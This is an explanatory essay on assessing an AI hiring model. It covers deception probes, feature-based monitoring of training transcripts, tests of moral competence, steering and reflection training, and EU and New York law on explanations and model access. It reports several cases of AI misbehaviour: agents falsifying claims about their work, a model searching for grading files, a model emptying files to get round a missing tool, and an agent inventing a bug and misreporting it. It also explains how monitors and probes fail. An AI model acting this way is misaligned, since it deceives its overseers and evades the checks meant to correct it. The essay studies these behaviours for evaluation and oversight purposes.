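Different kinds of deception may still need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because an auditor would have to choose in advance, though tests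 on artificial data suggest that knowing the type of deception is often sufficient to choose a good probe.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for falsification, in which an AI agent makes false claims about its work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that raised a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a threshold that did so on 1%.

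Suppose the hiring model writes 100,000 justifications, one per applicant, and 100 of them contain falsifications. If the probe worked equally well there, it would give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Falsifications caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the real cases, so each remaining alarm is even less likely to be right. An assessor could use such a probe to choose which justifications to check against the CVs, but not to accuse the model of lying in any particular one.

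The probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts of deception by a different model, Google's Gemini. The result therefore shows that a second model's activations can help detect falsification in a text, but not that the probe found an intention to deceive inside Gemini.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic uses features in a similar way, to select transcripts for review. While training Mythos Preview, it chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness, and regularly sampled transcripts. It flagged a transcript if one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

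This method used the activation of a "strategic manipulation" feature to find the model searching a computer for files that described how its task would be graded. In another transcript, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic traced the missing tool to a bug in the training task. The workaround was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same general procedure.

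Such monitoring can find problems that someone reading the transcripts might miss, but it covers only concepts that someone has chosen and that the autoencoder has learned. Training a model against an internal measure can also make the measure unreliable. Anthropic reports that it sometimes corrected training problems found through this monitoring but never used feature activations as a direct training signal.

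Many experiments in the Mythos Preview card used earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the behaviours may not represent those of the final version. The card is therefore better evidence about which problems an assessor should test for than about how often they occur in the released model. If the hiring model is built on a model whose weights are not public, the assessor can't repeat these internal measurements and has to rely on the developer's account or ask the developer to run them on the employer's prompt and CVs.

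## Assessing what a model's moral judgements rest on

Suppose the recruiter asks the hiring model whether she may use a false name to get into an applicant's private social media account, and the model's answer is no. The model may have given this answer because the plan involves deception and an invasion of privacy, or because the words "false name" resemble requests it was trained to refuse. The assessor could test this by asking whether the recruiter may look up novels that an applicant's CV lists as published under a false name. If the answer is again no, the model is probably responding to the phrase.

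In UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May calls the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs moral performance. Moral competence, in his usage, also requires that the outputs rest on morally relevant considerations. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) instead defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a model could do for irrelevant reasons. May's definition is more useful here because it distinguishes appropriate advice that rests on morally relevant considerations from appropriate advice that does not.

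### Whether the reasons matter

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because it is good for business. He thought the shopkeeper acts as duty requires, but that the action has no moral worth. Mill disagreed about the role of motive, and wrote that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing whether they act out of duty or in the hope of being paid. He thought the motive affects our opinion of the rescuer but not whether the rescue was right. An assessor who agrees with Mill, and wants to know only whether the model gives the right advice, has no reason to care about competence for its own sake.

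A rescuer who hopes to be paid may let a poor person drown. Competence therefore matters even to someone who cares only about outcomes, because it helps predict how a model will behave in untested conditions. May and his co-authors argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model's moral performance will be reliable at scale.

Philosophers who care about reasons disagree about which ones deserve credit. On one view, a person deserves credit only if they act because the action is right. Nomy Arpaly's counterexample is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. If she is right, a model could be competent without representing "ethical" or "wrong". It would need to represent that the recruiter's plan deceives someone, and to use that information.

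### A proposal for testing competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, with May and other academics, proposed a way to test models for moral competence. As UAB Reporter describes the proposal, models have already encountered the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so testers need new questions. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

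Testers should also vary the wording and format of each question. In one case the paper cites, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent, and says that models often struggle with concrete situations where values conflict.

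Most importantly, testers should change some facts that are morally relevant and others that aren't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie hides a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

An assessment needs to test both relevant and irrelevant changes to a question. Suppose the assessor writes 100 pairs of questions in which a relevant fact should reverse the answer, and 100 pairs in which only an irrelevant detail differs. A model that always says no never changes its answer, which is right for the second set but wrong for the first. A model that answers yes or no at random changes its answer in about 50 pairs of each set. A competent model would change its answer in nearly all of the first set and almost none of the second.

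May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. The proposed tests are behavioural, so an assessor might hope that internal evidence could show more directly which facts a judgement rests on.

### Which neurons appear under which wording

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) recorded which neurons were unusually active when the model answered 54 moral prompts. Thirty-one were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Fifteen of these versions changed how the trolley could be diverted or stopped, and sixteen changed who the people were. The other 23 prompts included classic dilemmas, policy questions and role-playing scenarios.

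The researchers used Transluce, a platform that provides an automatically written description of each neuron. It scores a neuron by dividing its activation by a value that the neuron exceeds about once in 100,000 tokens. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "safety". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense.

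About 5% of the recorded neurons were ethics-labelled in every group of prompts, but their rank differed. The highest-scoring ethics-labelled neuron was typically third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others. Many of the other prominent neurons and groups of neurons matched the setting:

| What the prompt described | What appeared prominently |
|---|---|
| Overriding the trolley's software | A neuron described as "Override" |
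| A laser sensor or a siren | A neuron described as "junction" |
| Five people of the user's faith, one of another | A large group of neurons for religious themes |
| Fans of rival sports teams | A group for sports, the largest of all |
| Cannibalism on a stranded spaceship | A group for cooking and food preparation |

Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's word choice selects a "frame", and that the model then works out its answer within that frame. This would be worrying if changing "lever" to "override" could change the verdict. But they acknowledge the simpler possibility that a neuron for "override" becomes active whenever the word appears and has no effect on the verdict.

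Moral vocabulary in a prompt did not reliably put ethics-labelled neurons near the top of the ranking. When the prompt asked the model to rank five moral values, the first such neuron came 78th. When it asked whether a man may steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife, the first one came third. The researchers conjecture that concrete harm to identifiable people matters more than moral words. They also report an exception, a question about the role of the United States in the world, where the first ethics-labelled neuron came second although nobody in particular was at risk.

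The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley prompts and made no clear recommendation in 11. It recommended against intervening in the remaining prompt, where diverting the trolley would save five wealthy people and kill one homeless person. When the groups were reversed, it recommended pulling the lever. Wealth may have influenced these answers, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the model's answers include some randomness and the researchers kept only one response per prompt.

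For several other reasons, these results can at most suggest hypotheses. The study used one small model and had no non-moral prompts for comparison. The verdicts and the neuron scores come from separate runs. The scores also combine activity on the prompt with activity on the answer, so an ethics-labelled neuron may have responded to the model's own moral language. The ranking depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. If that neuron is not counted as ethics-labelled, the highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron in the trolley prompts is typically 6th or 7th instead of 3rd.

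Most importantly, the researchers did not intervene on any neuron. They propose that future studies test for "mechanistic alignment", meaning that the features carrying ethically relevant information cause the model's moral conclusions even when the wording varies. Those features need not have ethical labels, much as Huck needed no concept of duty to respond to Jim. In a medical dilemma, for example, a good judgement could depend on a neuron for dangerous doses.

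### Steering moral judgements

Other researchers have intervened in models' internal processing. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They started from moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they computed a difference-of-means direction from short scenarios that involve it and others that don't. Some of the comparison scenarios broke only a social convention, which helps separate what is morally wrong from what is merely odd.

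They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The models' distinctions between the concerns matched human judgements before the training that turns them into assistants. That training changed some parts of the pattern but not others. Steering the models along a direction, or with matching sparse autoencoder features, shifted their moral outputs predictably.

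Yu and colleagues conclude that models have an internal moral structure and do more than mimic moral language. The steering results support the claim that these directions influence moral outputs, but they are weaker evidence that the directions represent moral concerns, because discussions of fairness and sanctity also differ in vocabulary and subject matter. A direction for disgust and bodily purity could pass the same tests. Yu and colleagues also suggest that the separation favours theories with several moral dimensions over those that reduce morality to harm. This is a limited test of that claim because they computed the directions from scenarios already sorted into the theory's five categories.

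Studies of ethical frameworks appear to contradict one another. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) describes the representations behind rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning as dissociable. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. It compares 48 steering directions per model with ten random ones, on eight situations not used to construct the directions and on two further sets of eight and sixteen.

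Both conclusions could be true. The second study computed each direction by comparing activations under an instruction to follow a framework with activations under a neutral instruction. Suppose this gives (3, 1) for consequences and (3, −1) for rules, where the first number reflects having any ethical framework to follow and the second distinguishes consequences from rules. A probe on the second number separates the frameworks perfectly. But the directions have a similarity of 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical, so adding either one to the activations has mostly the same effect. Steering with their difference, (0, 2), would be a better test of whether the model uses the distinction.

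The evidence for dissociable representations also depends on whether the steered activations were realistic. *Rule vs.Consequence* treats them as within the normal range because 94.2% of their values stayed within three standard deviations of their usual average. But 99.7% of values that follow a bell curve fall within those limits, so about 20 times as many as usual may have fallen outside.

Steering can also aim for a mixture of frameworks. In *Where Paths Split* (2026), a user requests a balance such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological (mostly about consequences and partly about duties). The method edits activations only in layers identified as branch points between the two kinds of reasoning, and a separate scorer estimates the balance in the resulting text. An answer could match the requested balance because it uses the right vocabulary, even if neither framework determined the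 verdict. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) instead applies a "moral direction" to the choices a model makes, so an assessor can judge those choices rather than moral language.

### Training a model on reflections it never writes

Anthropic has tried to influence conduct by training a model on what it would say about its conduct. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this as counterfactual reflection training. The idea follows from the workspace claim: if a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as follows:

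1. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model start on each one, and stopped it at a random turn.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
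4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the unfinished task and the question alone.

During testing, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and created one itself by editing the code. The model then had to write a progress report, where it could admit this or present the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-playing scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as telling a legal assistant to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay more. A language model scored the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

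Training made the model much more honest on both tests. After training, the Jacobian lens also showed words such as "ethical", "truth" and "transparent" more often before the model began to answer. To find out whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers ablated the directions for ethical and reflective words that had become more active, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

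| Test | Directions ablated? | Untrained model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | No | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Invented bug | Yes | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Hidden instruction | No | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Hidden instruction | Yes | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

On the first test, ablation removed about five-sixths of the trained model's advantage and left the untrained model's score unchanged. On the second, it made both models more deceptive, and the trained model kept about three-quarters of its advantage. Most of the improvement on the second test must therefore come from something else, possibly directions missing from the researchers' word list or changes that the lens doesn't detect.

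### Principles or ethical words

The result is some evidence that the model applies principles, because its progress reports became more honest even though the researchers never trained it on an honest progress report. The reflections were also about the details of each task, so the model could have learned to connect principles with the facts that make them relevant.

However, a looser association could produce the same result. If "honestly" and "transparent" are active, a model may become more likely to admit or disclose things, much as a poster about honesty might affect people who never think about why honesty matters. Both tests reward openness, so this tendency alone would be enough for a model to do well on them.

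A case where disclosure is wrong would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the hiring model about the person who got the job, whose CV mentions a serious illness. If reflection training made the model more likely to reveal the illness, the training would have strengthened an association with openness. A model that applied the principles should keep the illness private and say truthfully that it can't discuss other applicants. The assessor could then ablate the ethical directions and check whether the model still distinguished this case from one where it ought to disclose.

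Principles and associations needn't be entirely different. People also learn honesty partly through habit and praise. On a view like Arpaly's, competence requires the learned response to depend on the right facts, and a list of ethical words can't establish that it does.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that such words may reveal little about what a model will do. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for the rejected option 88% of the time. When they made it begin with a factual error instead, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

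### Who decides what is relevant

Every test of competence starts from a list of relevant considerations, and people disagree about what belongs on it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) keeps a moral rule and the available actions fixed while changing the context. In one example, the hostages in a kidnapping become "your family". Someone who thinks morality requires impartiality would want the model's verdict to stay the same, while someone who believes in special duties to relatives might want it to change. The study also uses steering to adjust how sensitive a model is to context, but no measurement can determine how sensitive it should be.

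The same is true of the directions Yu and colleagues found. If strengthening the authority direction makes a model condemn disobedience more harshly, some people will think the model has given weight to a real moral concern, and others will think it has confused morality with obedience.

Anthropic chose the principles used in reflection training. *Governing AI through character* points out that the company's own judgements often enter at this earlier stage, through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. This matters little when the test is whether the model admits it invented a bug, because few people would defend the lie, but it matters more when a principle sets how the model should weigh an applicant's privacy against an employer's interests.

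Haas and colleagues recognise this as the problem of pluralism and suggest that we may need different tests of moral competence for different cultures. Such tests would prevent one country's norms from becoming the standard everywhere, but people within a culture also disagree, so someone would still have to choose whose views count. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that we can't say whether AI could improve us morally until we determine what moral competence is.

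An assessor can at least write down the considerations before testing, say who chose them, and report the contested ones separately. For the recruiter's question, nearly everyone would include the deception. It is up to the employer to argue whether the job's access to clients' money also matters.

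## What the law requires to be explained and what internal evidence can supply

An employer can choose which moral considerations to test a hiring model for, but the law determines some of what the employer must explain. Suppose an employer in the European Union rejects Ana because the model gave her a 4. She may have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the EU's 2024 AI Act. The AI Act also creates duties between the company that develops and sells a system (the provider) and the company that uses it (the deployer).

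| Duty | Who receives the information | What it should let them do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The affected person | Contest the decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | Understand the system's role in the decision | August 2026, though this is disputable |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Interpret the output and use it properly | December 2027 |
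| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Notice faults and override the output | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Regulators and companies that build on a model | Judge its abilities, limits and risks | August 2025 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Applicants and the public | Compare selection rates | July 2023 |

### A refused phone contract

The leading case on the GDPR is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs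 that this did not match the assessment the phone company had used, so the explanation was probably not faithful.

That court's expert thought CK should receive the data used about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges that earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information. This would work well for a credit score that adds up points. For a language model, the formula includes billions of weights, and nobody could contest a decision by reading them.

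The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. People must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, adds that they must be able to understand how the system used that data.

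The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. But the CJEU also suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. An assessor can find this out by editing the inputs, without examining the model's activations. Several different procedures could respond to those edits in the same way, so a company could follow the CJEU's suggestion without knowing which one its model uses. The standard is still sensible if the aim is to let people contest decisions, since Ana can challenge the weight given to her career gap without knowing which neurons responded to it.

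This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Ana's case probably qualifies, because the recruiter never considers applicants who score below 7. It might not if the recruiter read every CV and often overruled the score.

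### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act's right to an explanation can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's text of Article 86, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and credit assessment. It must also significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

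Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR right does. Article 86 would therefore matter most to Ana if a recruiter had read her CV and then relied on the score.

BEUC also argues that the explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It reasons that the CJEU interpreted the right under the GDPR by asking what the information was for. However, Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a deployer could describe both without discussing the training data.

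Article 86's start date is also uncertain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the affected uses. Although the chapter containing Article 86 was not postponed, the provision that classifies systems as high-risk was, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

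Existing systems may remain exempt for longer. The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems put on the market before December 2027 only if the design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A vendor that sells its hiring system before December 2027 and leaves the design alone might therefore avoid these duties. If the vendor later retrains the model, the exemption could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

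### What the employer could tell Ana

Suppose the assessor runs each of the following versions of Ana's application 20 times, because the model's answers vary slightly. The figures are invented.

| Version of the application | Average score | Runs scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 4.0 | 0 |
| With a man's first name | 4.1 | 0 |
| Career gap due to a layoff, not childcare | 5.0 | 1 |
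| No career gap | 5.8 | 3 |
| Foreign qualification described as equivalent to a local one | 6.1 | 6 |
| No career gap and equivalent qualification | 7.6 | 18 |

The employer could then write:

> We used an AI system to score your application from 1 to 10. It read your CV and the job description. Our recruiter considers only applications that score 7 or more, and yours scored 4. We tested which changes to your CV would have raised the score. Describing your foreign accounting qualification as equivalent to a local one raised it to about 6, as did removing the four-year gap in your employment. Making both changes raised it to between 7 and 8. If you had given a layoff as the reason for the gap instead of childcare, your score would have been about 5. Changing your first name to a man's made almost no difference. These tests show what affected your score, but not the steps by which the system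 reached it. You can send us further information, ask a member of staff to reconsider your application, or contest the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

Ana could respond by proving that her qualification is equivalent. She could also ask a lawyer whether penalising childcare more than a layoff discriminates against women. The employer therefore has a reason to leave out the third paragraph, and the CJEU's suggestion does not specify which changes a company must report. A CV with 20 facts allows 20 single changes and 190 pairs, so a company could report only harmless ones. A fairer rule would require companies to report the changes with the largest effects, plus any that relate to a protected characteristic.

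The model's own two-sentence justification, though easier to send Ana, can leave out what influenced the score. An employer that sent it without testing it could repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from local explainability, which concerns why a model gave a particular output. The letter is a local explanation. An attribution graph of Ana's score could support the letter if auditors managed to trace one, but the graph would be too complicated to send her.

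Internal evidence could matter more if the dispute reached a court. The GDPR generally forbids basing these automated decisions on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for a substantial public interest. Suppose an applicant's CV mentions volunteering for a stammering charity, and the model infers that he stammers. Editing the CV would show that mentioning the charity affected the decision, while intervening on the model's representation of speech difficulties, with random directions as a control, could help show that the inference did. The CJEU did not address in this case whether a decision is "based on" health data if the information exists only in a model's activations.

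### What the vendor owes the employer

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the systems' output and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also cover, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

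Behavioural tests can supply most of this. For example, a vendor that knows racial gaps grow when a prompt includes realistic company details should report that, whether or not it can explain why. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explainability techniques to several of these clauses, but Article 13 requires no particular technique. A vendor could therefore cite the model's written justifications as its explanatory feature. The employer should ask how often those justifications omit something that changed the score.

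Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They also need to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

A vendor could add a probe that warns the recruiter when the model seems to be using a protected characteristic. The recruiter would learn to ignore the probe if it often gave false alarms, and when it gave no warning she might trust a score she should question. Natural language descriptions of activations pose a greater risk of automation bias than the probe would, because they are easy to read even when false.

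The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that deployers must also tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. Without this notice, Ana might never know she could ask for an explanation.

### Duties of general-purpose model developers

Many hiring systems run on a general-purpose model from another company. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The documentation covers matters such as the architecture, the number of weights and the training process, but it does not have to explain how the model computes its answers.

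Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, test them adversarially and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Internal evidence can contribute directly to this work, for instance by showing whether a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, but developers could still meet the duty with behavioural tests alone.

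Developers can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories to external evaluations of models with systemic risk, except in cases such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Parliament and Council say such codes have limited legal effect, and following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. According to the law firm Reed Smith, formal enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models begins on 2 August 2026.

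### Laws about outcomes

Other laws do not require an explanation of how a system reached its decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. For each sex and for racial and ethnic groups, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a model selects 20% of men and 16% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

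Illinois also focuses on effects. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for those groups. Employers must also give notice that they use AI. The ban on using postcodes this way avoids one problem from the section on discrimination, because an assessor might not have to prove that a model inferred race from a postcode to show that the employer should not have used it.

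Compliance with these laws is much easier to check than a claim about mechanisms. But a published ratio would not explain why Ana was rejected, and a tool with equal selection rates could still penalise women who have taken time off for childcare.

Measuring selection rates by ethnicity requires data that the GDPR restricts. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended an existing exception so that deployers can also use such data to detect and correct bias. Deployers can do so only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not require them to test for bias. But Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), permits national laws that protect workers better when employers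 use AI, though it may not cover job applicants.

### Who may inspect the model

None of these duties gives Ana or the employer's assessor access to a model's weights or activations. Even the vendor may not have them if its hiring system sends each CV to another company's model. Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply, and the 2026 changes added fines for breaches. The vendor could use such an agreement to have the model's developer run internal tests on the employer's prompt. But the Act does not require internal evidence, so the developer could argue that the vendor doesn't need it.

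Regulators have stronger powers. Under Article 74, national authorities can get the documentation and training data of a high-risk system. If reviewing these and running other tests is not enough, they can also request its source code. For a language model, training data may be more useful than source code, as Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective suggests. Source code would reveal little without the model's weights.

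The Act provides for access to a model's parameters (its weights) when an outside body has to certify a system before sale. Among Annex III systems, this currently applies only to biometric ones, such as facial recognition, while vendors of hiring systems assess their own systems.

The broadest new power belongs to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 changes, it has been able to order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and it can appoint independent experts and auditors to help it. These powers apply mainly when the same corporate group develops both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If an independent vendor built the hiring system on another company's model, a national authority would normally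 be responsible.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means. A chat interface would allow only behavioural tests, so an order for an internal audit should explicitly require access to activations and permission to change them. The order should also allow enough computing time, since certifying even a narrow claim about a mechanism can take tens of thousands of runs.

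Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can ask the responsible market authority for documentation they need to enforce anti-discrimination laws, and that authority can get it from the vendor or employer. Equality bodies could use the documentation to check what the vendor tested, but having it doesn't entitle them to run experiments on the model.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies can object that access would expose trade secrets. EU law defines these as information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of most commercial models fit this definition. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access that would expose trade secrets.

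The CJEU rejected that general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the CVs of applicants who scored higher than Ana. This is a good compromise in principle, because someone other than the company can check the explanation. But a judge who received a model's weights would need an expert to run experiments on them.

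The security objection is more serious for the most capable models. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. This is a strong reason not to send weights to every employer's assessor, but auditors can do most internal tests without a copy. They could write the code for a probe or intervention, have the developer run it on its own computers, and receive only the results.

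The auditors would then have to trust that the developer ran the auditors' code on the same version of the model that the hiring system uses. An authority could reduce this problem by supervising the run and recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string that changes if any weight does. The developer should also agree not to train the model against the auditors' probes, since that could make the probes unreliable in later audits.
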